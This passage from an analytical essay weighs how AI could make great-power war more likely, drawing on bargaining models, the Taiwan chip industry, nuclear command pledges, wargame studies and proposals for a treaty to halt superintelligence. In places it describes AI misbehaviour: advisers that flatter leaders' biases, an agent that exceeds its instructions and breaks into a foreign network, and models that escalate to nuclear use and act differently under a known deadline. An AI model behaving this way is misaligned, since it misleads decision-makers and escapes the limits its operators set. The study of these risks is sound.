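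Since both options were always reasonable, the experiment doesn't show that experts accept false answers. But intelligence analysts often have to choose between defensible readings, such as whether troop movements are an exercise or preparation for an invasion. If they take the AI's reading and remember it as their own, their agreement is much weaker confirmation than a president might think.

The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may similarly amplify leaders' biases by repeating their own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". In Fearon's model, such overconfidence can close the bargaining range. In the earlier example, where war cost each side 0.1 of the prize, the range would close if each leader's AI adviser inflated that leader's estimated chance of winning by 0.15.

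The range closes only when the two errors add up to more than the two sides' combined costs, here 0.2. The costs of a nuclear war would be so high that ordinary flattery alone couldn't close the range. A leader would also have to misjudge those costs, for example if an AI wrongly assured them that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate.

### Less time to decide

Armed forces want AI partly for its speed, and people do make bad mistakes when rushed. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of its own navy's fighter jets over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a voice on the radio saying "Stop shooting at us". Investigators found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Nothing in this account attributes the mistake to AI. Depending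 on its quality, an automated system might have recognised the jet or fired at several more before anyone could intervene.

Automation is most dangerous where two sides' systems react to each other. Suppose each side responds to the other's last move with 20 percent more force. After ten moves, the force used is about six times as large (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If each move takes a day, diplomats have more than a week to stop the escalation, but if each takes a second, the exchange is over before anyone can intervene. If each side instead responded with 20 percent less force, the same speed would end the clash almost at once. The danger therefore comes from combining speed with a rule that escalates. Each government may not know what rule the other has programmed, or how its own system would behave against it.

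Nuclear warning leaves the least room for error. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles. He was relying on knowledge that wasn't in the satellite data. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10. An alarm is then real only about 1 percent of the time, however clear the sensor readings look. But if a severe crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 10, the same alarm is real about half the time. An automated system that responded correctly in a calm year could be disastrous in a crisis, and a human officer would also find it much harder to wait.

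### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear launch

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, an American defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Russia had made no comparable pledge by the end of 2025. Its Soviet-era Perimeter system could reportedly pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if an attack killed the leadership. The United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on AI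 in nuclear command systems that the UN General Assembly adopted in late 2025.

American protections may also have weakened. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 along with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to take people out of nuclear decisions. Gulf News reports that the three senators criticised the current administration for revoking the memorandum. The revocation doesn't repeal the defence law and isn't evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch.

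None of these promises is a treaty with inspections. It is hard to see how inspectors would check one, because they would have to examine a rival's most secret software and then judge whether an officer with four minutes to approve a recommendation is really deciding anything. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the final decision, so a leader could keep to it while acting on an AI system's false warning. Human control left a similar risk in the ship incident, where people made every decision and nearly made the wrong one. The chatbot issued no military orders, as Perfil notes.

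### Forged and manipulated information

Forgeries can deceive governments that have no AI. In 1870 Bismarck edited a telegram about a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it sounded insulting to both countries, and France declared war within a week. Bismarck expected war, but a forger with smaller aims could also start a conflict he couldn't stop. After the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. In 2016 a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel publicly that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

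AI mainly makes such tricks easier and more convincing. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to at least three foreign ministers. No crisis followed. A simple defence is to call back on a trusted line, but this works best when there is time and the two governments are still talking. If a forged video reaches an angry public first, a leader could also come under pressure to act despite knowing it is false.

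Good forgeries also make people doubt true messages. A leader who receives a recording of an enemy general ordering a retreat, or a sincere call explaining that a missile launch was an accident, may reasonably wonder whether it is real.

The chatbot in the ship incident drew on public sources as well as classified ones. A third country could mislead such a system by planting false shipping records or web pages where it will find them, though there is no evidence that anyone did so in this case. An analyst who would never trust an unknown website might well trust a summary based on it, particularly if the summary also cites intercepted messages.

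### An intrusion that no government ordered

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks by operating software itself. If an agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into a foreign computer network, the victim may think another state ordered the attack. For instance, an agent testing security might follow a connection out of its test environment into a real power company's network.

Victims have made this mistake about human hackers. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into several American military networks. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The investigators had time to do this because the networks were unclassified and nobody had been hurt.

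An AI agent could make the investigation harder. Investigators usually identify an attacker from its tools, servers and apparent aims. An agent might use whatever tools it finds, and its apparent aims might make no sense as government policy. But even if an AI carried out the attack, a government could still be behind it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

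A denial wouldn't help much. Suppose the victim thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other government ordered the intrusion. Guilty and innocent governments would both deny it, so a denial should leave the estimate at 80 percent. Opening the agent's logs to inspectors would be more informative. If an innocent government would do so 60 percent of the time and a guilty one 10 percent, the victim's estimate falls to 40 percent if the logs are opened and rises to 90 percent if they aren't. But the logs of an advanced AI system may contain the secrets that rivals in an AI race most want, so even an innocent government would have a strong reason to refuse.

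Even when the facts are known, it may be unclear who is to blame. Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a government is responsible for its own agencies even when they exceed their orders, but normally not for a private company unless it directed or controlled the company's conduct. An AI agent built by a company, rented by a ministry and acting against instructions fits neither category well. Chinese military researchers have treated an American company's AI as an extension of state power, so they might not accept the distinction between company and state.

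### Language models playing national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, also tested what happens when language models make the decisions themselves. In each game, eight copies of the same model led eight invented countries for fourteen simulated days. Each copy could choose among 27 actions, from sending a message to launching a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model played ten games that began with a calm world, ten with an invasion and ten with a cyberattack, for a total of 150 games.

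All five models showed some escalation, even from the calm start, and they tended to get into arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare, and were most common with a version of GPT-4 that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made many of the same choices as the experts but could be more aggressive.

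Those models are now very old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used three from 2025 in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026): GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis. On every turn they assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

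At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games, and 16 games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. After an opponent used a tactical weapon, models de-escalated only 18 percent of the time. No model surrendered or fully gave way. Deliberate all-out nuclear war was rare, though Gemini chose it once.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but in games with a known final turn it escalated sharply and won 75 percent. An official who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

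These games show little about how often human governments would use nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, and leaders have backed down in several crises, as Khrushchev did over Cuba. Human players in exercises have also generally been more reluctant than the models to use them. Payne designed the crisis to be severe, and the models faced no real consequences. The 21 games are not independent, because the same three models played all of them under similar instructions. Differently worded instructions might have changed the rate of nuclear use considerably.

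The games are more useful as tests of a possible adviser. A president could reject a model's advice, but a model that repeatedly listed limited nuclear use as an ordinary option and never listed a concession could shift the discussion without anyone noticing. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more readily than others. A government's choice of supplier could therefore affect the advice it gets in a crisis, and rival governments might get advice with very different leanings.

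### Confused leaders or better judgement

All these errors would be more dangerous in a fast-changing world. In *AI Takeoff and Nuclear War* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that automated research would speed up technology, including military technology, until some of the conditions that keep the peace today disappeared. He sees two dangers. One is that there would no longer be any arrangement that every power preferred to war, perhaps because one state was about to outmatch all the others and couldn't promise restraint. The other is that leaders would fail to reach such an arrangement even though one existed.

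He calls the second danger a "failure to navigate". Leaders who misunderstood their position might hold out for terms they wrongly thought fair. The only stable agreements might be complicated and unprecedented, so governments might not recognise or trust them in time. Some leaders might also prefer war because it would help them consolidate power. The superpowers took decades to work out deterrence, with several narrow escapes, and leaders in a fast transition might have to adapt to a comparable change every year. This seems to me the strongest reason to expect more misjudgement, although it depends on AI progress changing military power faster than institutions can learn.

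The opposing argument is that people already misjudge badly and AI could help them do better. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers the investigation of a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in late February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times report it relies on, the main failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that didn't share information. Better AI might have connected the note to the target list. But people can also use the strike to argue for less AI in targeting, because the senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, apparently the same attack.

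AI could also help prevent wars that begin in false optimism. When Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 100%. If both had trusted the same accurate forecast, they would have had a better chance of reaching a settlement. Cotton-Barratt wants developers to speed up work on AI tools that help leaders understand a changing world, and on AI judges that rivals could both trust to oversee agreements. He also recommends spreading knowledge of the strategic situation and making commitments to share the power that AI brings.

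But both sides would have to trust such tools, and Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe the forecasts of an American system.

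## Wars over chips, territory and upheaval at home

AI could help cause a great-power war long before anyone came close to superintelligence. States might fight over the factories that make AI chips, or revive old territorial claims because new weapons seem to make the territory possible to capture. Governments destabilized by mass unemployment might look for enemies abroad.

### Six routes from AI to war

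The RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak set out the main possibilities in a 2025 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. A summary by RAND gives the six:

- Shifts in the balance of power: a state gains large military or economic advantages from AI, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
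- Preventive war: leaders fear that a rival will gain such advantages and consider attacking first.
- Cheaper aggression: AI reduces the human and material losses that leaders expect from a war.
- Upheaval at home: AI disrupts the economy and society, and leaders try to turn people's frustration against another country.
- Accidents: an AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
- Distorted decisions: AI tools give leaders false or very hawkish advice.

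Burdette and his co-authors think these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the risk further.

These restraints work better against some of the six causes of war than others. Nuclear deterrence is the best protection against the first three, because cheap drones are of little use to a state that expects to lose its cities. It does less to stop a leader who wants a distraction, since he can pick an enemy without nuclear weapons. Human oversight is the main protection against accidents and bad advice, and it worked only just in time in the case of the Chinese ship in 2026.

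The word "directly" also matters, because a small war can draw in larger powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) questions the common assumption that only conflict between great powers could lead to catastrophe. One of its hypotheses is that smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely, perhaps by spreading AI capabilities, eroding norms, or making the great powers feel more threatened. The paper doesn't estimate the risk of great-power war.

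### Taiwan and its chip factories

China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before the island made advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips now comes from Taiwan, and they expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

That share depends on what one counts. The usual figure of about 90 percent comes from an estimate by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make logic chips, which compute rather than store data, in the generations below 10 nanometres. In 2024 the same organisations put Taiwan's share at 69 percent for 2022 and expected it to fall to 47 percent by 2032 as plants opened elsewhere. Taiwan's share is probably higher for the processors that train the largest AI models, because Nvidia relies heavily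 on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them.

Many people in Taiwan call its chip industry a "silicon shield" against invasion. An invasion would interrupt the supply of chips to Chinese factories as well as American ones and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, around a tenth of its annual output. China probably could not capture the industry in working order, because the plants need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and thousands of engineers, many of whom might flee.

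But Chinese leaders wouldn't need working plants if their aim was to deprive the United States of them. Suppose that losing Taiwan's chips would set each country back by 10 units, giving both the same reason to keep the peace. Since October 2022, however, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. If China gets few of these chips anyway, it might lose only 3 units while the United States still lost 10. Chinese leaders who think about their own losses would then have less reason to keep the peace. For leaders who care mainly about their position relative to the United States, destroying the plants would bring a relative gain of 7 units instead of none.

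This doesn't make an invasion sensible. China also buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, and sanctions or a blockade could harm China far more than the loss of AI chips. Export controls may also slow the development of Chinese military AI, which would make an invasion harder. Still, the controls remove one of China's reasons for restraint, and American policymakers should count that as a drawback.

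Building chip plants outside Taiwan also has mixed effects on the risk of war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. China would then gain less by cutting off Taiwan. But the United States would also lose less if Taiwan fell, so Chinese leaders might doubt that the US would fight for the island. They might also want to act before the new plants opened, while threatening the chip supply still gave them leverage.

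In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's research on global and emerging risks, expects the great powers to struggle to turn AI advantages into dominance because they will still depend on other countries for key resources, inputs and markets. That dependence may make a state careful not to offend its suppliers, or tempt it to seize one of them.

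Predictions of a conflict over Taiwan are often about China's readiness to fight rather than its intention to. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this didn't mean Xi had decided to invade. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power said that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In the Atlantic Council survey published in 2025, 65 percent of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. In 2023 the Metaculus forecast for a war between the United States and China before 2035 was 17 percent. None of these figures separates the effect of chips from that of the older dispute over Taiwan.

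### Conquest that looks cheap

According to Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, wars often begin when an attacker thinks it has found a quick, easy way to win, frequently with a new technology. In 1914 German leaders counted on their railways and industry to defeat France in time to turn on Russia. After beating France in 1940, Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy, and Putin may have expected Ukraine to fall almost as easily as Crimea had in 2014. AI might encourage the same mistake, especially if it seemed to offer a way to eliminate the enemy's leaders at the start.

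These examples can't show how often new weapons lead to war, because they leave out governments that acquired a new weapon and stayed at peace. Some attackers also judged correctly, including Azerbaijan, which in 2020 used drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence and won back territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh within 44 days.

In Fearon's model, lowering the cost of war isn't enough to cause fighting. If autonomous weapons cut A's cost from 0.1 to 0.02 in the earlier example, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.7. If A holds 0.55, it now has a believable threat, but B can still keep the peace with a small concession. However, the two sides have less room for error. A combined overestimate of 0.12 is now enough to close the range, instead of 0.2, so weapons that lower the cost of war are most dangerous when leaders are overconfident.

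In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026) think AI could give large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons a significant advantage over small numbers of excellent ones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example from their report in which 950 simple drones defeat 300 excellent autonomous jets.

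The numbers fit Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Suppose each jet destroys enemies nine times as fast as each drone does. If *J* jets meet *D* drones, the jets are lost at a rate proportional to *D* and the drones at a rate proportional to 9*J*. Then 9*J*² − *D*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the jets win only if 3*J* is larger than *D*. Three hundred jets would fight 900 drones to a draw but lose to 950, about 300 of which would survive. The 950 drones are the better purchase unless a jet costs less than about 3.2 times as much as a drone.

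This calculation does not favour the attacker. Taiwan could send a swarm against an invasion fleet, although China makes most of the world's commercial drones and could probably replace its losses faster. The law also assumes that every aircraft can find an enemy to shoot at. Burdette and colleagues think armies can offset better sensors with better deception, and that AI could make military networks more resistant to cyberattack in the long term. They advise the United States to prepare for enemies that adapt and not to count on an unassailable lead. An attacker that had tested its swarm only against today's defences could easily underestimate how much those defences would change.

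Bombing with AI is also much easier than conquering with it. The American military struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) explains that AI tools helped it combine intelligence, prioritise targets and plan strikes. But an army has to stay in a city to rule it. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that warfare would probably shift to swarms over the next several decades. A government that tried conquest before then would still have to risk large numbers of soldiers.

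If robots did reduce those losses, the public might be more willing to support a war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a RAND doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. The study covered only one imagined war in one country, and an autocrat may not need much public support. The dissertation also suggests that the United States could deter aggression by improving its chances of winning and making its forces cheaper to mobilise, which would make its promises to defend a third country more credible to other states.

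### Upheaval at home

In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Jonathan Welburn describes a worst case in which the owners of capital hold all the new technology, wealth and decision-making power. He thinks this would not necessarily be permanent but could do harm for generations. His colleague Benjamin Boudreaux worries about a slower decline, in which AI spreads mistrust and weakens institutions. Boudreaux adds that international competition over AI could make it harder to respond to a pandemic or to climate change.

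Neither of them predicts a war, but political scientists have a theory of diversionary war that would link such upheaval to one. In this theory, a leader in trouble at home attacks another country to rally public support.

Fearon left such leaders out of his basic model, but the same example can be changed to show their effect. Suppose A's leader expects a war to save his job, which is worth 0.25 of the prize to him. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and its losses from fighting equal 0.1 of the prize, the leader will demand at least 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.75 to keep the peace. B will concede at most 0.7, so they fight, although A's citizens would have accepted as little as 0.5.

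The standard example of a war driven by unrest at home is Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in April 1982, three days after large protests against its military government. Crowds cheered the invasion, but Argentina lost the war and the junta's leader lost power in June. In 2010 the political scientist Taylor Fravel re-examined this case and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. He found little evidence that domestic unrest drove either decision, and thought that the disputes and failed attempts at pressure explained the invasions better.

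Statistical studies have reached conflicting results. A 2003 study by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders were less likely to start an international crisis when they were in greater danger of losing office. China's record also counts against the theory. In earlier work, Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, though not over Taiwan, and that it was more willing to compromise when its government felt insecure at home.

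Deliberate diversion therefore looks like a minor cause of war. A weak government might still find it hard to back down in a crisis that began for other reasons, because its opponents at home would call the retreat a humiliation. AI could also make the historical record a less reliable guide. A leader whose police and army were mostly machines would need less public support, so he would have less reason to seek a diversion. He would also have less to fear from losing a war, and that fear is probably one reason insecure leaders have avoided starting crises.

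The upheaval could also come faster than governments can respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years, with 30 newly independent states forming in a single year. Industrial countries took decades to build unemployment insurance and pensions. If change came that fast, governments would have a few years to build similar programs, and many of the people who needed help would already be out of work.

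### What growth and monitoring could do for peace

AI could also remove some reasons for fighting. Rendall and colleagues note that economic growth might ease tensions and encourage liberalisation, and that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions the possibility of enough material abundance for everyone to live in a way that today's billionaires would envy.

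Suppose a country could make its economy a tenth larger by seizing a neighbour. If it grows at 2 percent a year, it needs almost five years to gain as much peacefully. If it grows at 20 percent, it needs little more than six months, so it would lose more from a war that stopped growth for a year than it would gain from the conquest.

Norman Angell argued in 1909 that conquest doesn't pay when countries are tied together by trade and credit, but five years later they went to war anyway. Conquest can also pay if the occupier is ruthless. Germany, for example, extracted a great deal from occupied France in the Second World War. AI might make this easier, because an occupier who got control of the software in automated factories and power plants might be able to keep them running without relying on skilled workers, who can flee or work badly.

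Growth also can't increase the supply of everything that states want. China and an independent Taiwanese government can't both rule Taiwan, however rich they become, and one state's gain in relative military power is always another's loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect races to grab resources in space. If growth comes to some countries much earlier than to others, the balance of power shifts, and scholars since Thucydides have regarded such shifts as a cause of war. Chorev expects the gap between the great powers and emerging powers to widen, because none of the latter has the combination of chips, computing, capital, talent and energy needed to develop frontier AI.

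Better monitoring could make agreements easier to keep. Suppose a state gains 1 if it breaks an agreement undetected and loses 2 if it is caught. It will cheat if it puts the chance of being caught below one in three. If AI searched satellite images so well that this chance rose from 20 to 50 percent, cheating would no longer be worthwhile. Monitoring works best for things that are hard to hide, such as the fleet China would have to assemble to invade Taiwan, and much less well for AI research, which is hard to see from outside.

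### The same disputes inside a federation

A world federation that controlled its members' armed forces would remove much of the motive for conquest. No member could expect to keep territory it had taken with drones if a far stronger federal force would take it back. The United States would also have less reason to restrict chip sales to China, because it wouldn't need to fear a Chinese army.

Taiwan would lose much of its military importance, but the members would still have to decide whether it joined separately or as part of China, and they might be unable to form the federation until they did. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt writes that leaders may be very reluctant to give up sovereignty even when global coordination requires it, either from conviction or for fear of looking unpatriotic.

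Unification would leave unemployment and concentrated wealth almost unchanged. Poor regions might resent the few places that owned the chips and data centres, much as poor countries might today, and could try to secede. A federal leader in trouble would have no foreign country to attack but could still turn people against a region or a minority. Most armed conflicts since 1945 have been fought mainly within states, so a single government would not guarantee an end to them.

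Cheap autonomous weapons could make domestic conflicts worse. Rebels could fight without recruiting many people, and a faction that gained control of the federal government's autonomous weapons could stage a coup without persuading thousands of soldiers to join it.

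## Force used to enforce or resist a global authority

States might fight over a world government before it exists. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states will entrust their defence to a central agency only if it can protect them. The more powerful the states are, and the more they fear one another, the more powerful the agency has to be. But a powerful agency is also more valuable to control and more dangerous if a rival captures it. He therefore thought the prospect of world government "would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war". A state might sincerely agree to disarm and still hide some weapons or place loyal officers in the common army, in case its rivals did the same.

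### How smaller unions fared

Waltz's reasoning should also apply to unions that cover only part of the world, so past unions provide a rough test of it. Six Australian colonies federated in 1901 after their voters approved the plan, and within months they handed their small armies to the new government. In 1933 Western Australians voted about two to one to secede. The British Parliament refused to act on their petition, and the state stayed in the federation without armed conflict.

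In Switzerland, the prospect of a stronger central government led to civil war. Seven Catholic cantons had formed a defensive league because they distrusted the liberal majority, and in 1847 the federal assembly sent an army to dissolve the league. The war lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people. The winners adopted a federal constitution the next year.

The American Civil War began more than seventy years after the union formed, but control of the central government was at stake then too. Although Lincoln had promised not to abolish slavery where it already existed, seven states seceded before he took office because their leaders feared what a hostile majority would later do with federal power. The war killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

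Break-ups have varied just as much. In 1990 Yugoslavia's federal army tried to disarm the republics' defence forces, and the wars that began the following year killed more than 100,000 people. Czechoslovakia split peacefully at the start of 1993, after dividing its army's equipment roughly two to one between Czechs and Slovaks.

A common government doesn't always lead to civil war, and the danger seems greatest when one group expects another to control the central government permanently. But the record of past federations probably makes federation look safer than it is, because it leaves out unions that never formed because their prospective members distrusted one another. Australians also shared a language and the protection of the British navy, while the United States and China have much less in common.

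### Limited federal designs

The political scientist Daniel Deudney objects that Waltz recognises only two kinds of order, anarchy and hierarchy. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney adds a third, "negarchy", in which the members of a union restrain both one another and the central authority. His main example is the United States before 1861. The federal government had a small army, the states kept their militias, and the constitution divided power so that no one could easily seize all of it. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons make a worldwide union of this kind necessary, but he also fears that an ordinary world state could become despotic.

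Such limits can make joining much less risky. Suppose staying outside the union is worth 0.5 to a state. Inside, it spends less on arms and no longer risks war, so membership is worth 0.6 if the union works as promised, but only 0.1 if a hostile majority takes over. The state gains by joining if it thinks a hostile takeover is less than 20 percent likely. If courts, vetoes and some forces of its own guarantee it 0.4 even under a hostile majority, that threshold rises to 50 percent. The limits also reduce what anyone can win by capturing the centre, which weakens the motive Waltz describes.

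Armed forces that protect a member from an abusive centre also weaken the union, because they let the member defy a fair one. State militias helped the South raise armies quickly in 1861. Nuclear weapons make a compromise between these risks harder, because a member that kept even a few could defy the centre indefinitely.

### The transition problem

Even a well-designed union has to replace national armies with a common force. *World Peace through World Law* (1958), by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, contains one of the most detailed plans for doing this. All nations would disarm together over ten years, giving up a tenth of their forces each year, so that no country had to disarm first. A United Nations force of several hundred thousand troops would take over from the national armies. It would recruit mainly from smaller countries, and no country could supply more than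 3 percent of it.

Equal cuts keep two rivals level only if both are honest, and the incentive to cheat grows as their arsenals shrink. Suppose each has 1,000 warheads and inspectors could miss 20. At the start, 20 hidden warheads would hardly matter. Once both sides had cut their declared stocks to 20, a side that had hidden 20 more would have twice as many as its rival, and after the final cut it would be the only nuclear power.

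The common force would have to be able to deal with that cheat. Clark and Sohn didn't give their force nuclear weapons, but they let a separate UN authority keep some in reserve for use if a state used or threatened to use its own. Whoever controlled that reserve would control the world's only legal nuclear weapons, the kind of prize Waltz had in mind.

A world union could also face states that refuse to join. The American constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, giving in days after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. A world union could put similar pressure on a small country. But if China or the United States stayed out, the members could hardly disarm, and the outsider would see the union as an alliance against it.

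Finally, a member has to trust a centre that will later be stronger than it. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, because a centre that has disarmed its members can rewrite the terms they agreed to. Eritrea entered a federation with Ethiopia in 1952 under a UN plan that gave it its own parliament. The emperor's government abolished the federation ten years later, and Eritreans fought until 1991 to leave. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, which it had never fully controlled, in return for promises to respect its borders. Since Russia's invasions of 2014 and 2022, few governments are likely to find such promises reassuring.

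### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan failed on most of these points. It grew out of a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal delivered to the American government in March 1946. Under the report's scheme, an international authority would own uranium mines and dangerous plants, and would spread the plants among many countries. If a state seized the plants on its territory, everyone would notice, and the other states would have plants on theirs and time to respond. The report relied on this warning and said little about punishment.

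Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added the clause on punishing violators without a veto. Acheson thought this was a mistake. He believed that only war could punish a great power, so the clause was useless and would make the Soviet Union see the plan as a threat.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should disarm first. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the bomb and destroying all existing ones within three months, before any serious system of inspection was in place. Under his plan, the Americans would destroy their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building one. The American plan left the Soviet Union exposed too, because the Soviets would have to stop their own work while the Americans kept their bombs.

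Soviet leaders also had reason to doubt that they would have much say in the authority. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan at the end of 1946, ten members supported it, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan would also have let inspectors travel through a closed country, where they would have seen much besides uranium. It didn't help that the US Navy set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks.

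In August 1945 Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that stopped it. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore only weak evidence against a better design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has lasted for decades, partly because it let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. An agreement to halt superintelligence would have to restrain the two leading AI powers as well.

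### An agreement to halt superintelligence

Such an agreement would create a much narrower authority than a world state. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft and noted that few people had tried to write one. The fullest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that might last decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and other countries would join.

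The draft limits AI training by computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. These limits are strict by present standards. They would have banned the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

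Inspectors would enforce the limits by keeping track of chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a small unmonitored group with 16 could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the higher limit of 10²⁴. A hundred such groups that pooled their chips could reach the higher limit in about two weeks, so inspectors would also have to look for networks of small sites.

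Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, spying, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to large sites, though tamper-resistant controls on the chips might later reduce that need. The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms can make AI more capable without more chips.

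Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that inspection of this kind can work. In their chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector who checks what an AI system is for may need to see its algorithms, training data and how the army uses it, and could learn how to defeat that army, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks and ships. Vaynman and Volpe think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail because states would refuse such inspections.

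One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by running it on different hardware or marking it in ways outsiders can check. Similarly, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way in the 1960s, but later put the missiles in hardened silos and left the launchers above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets.

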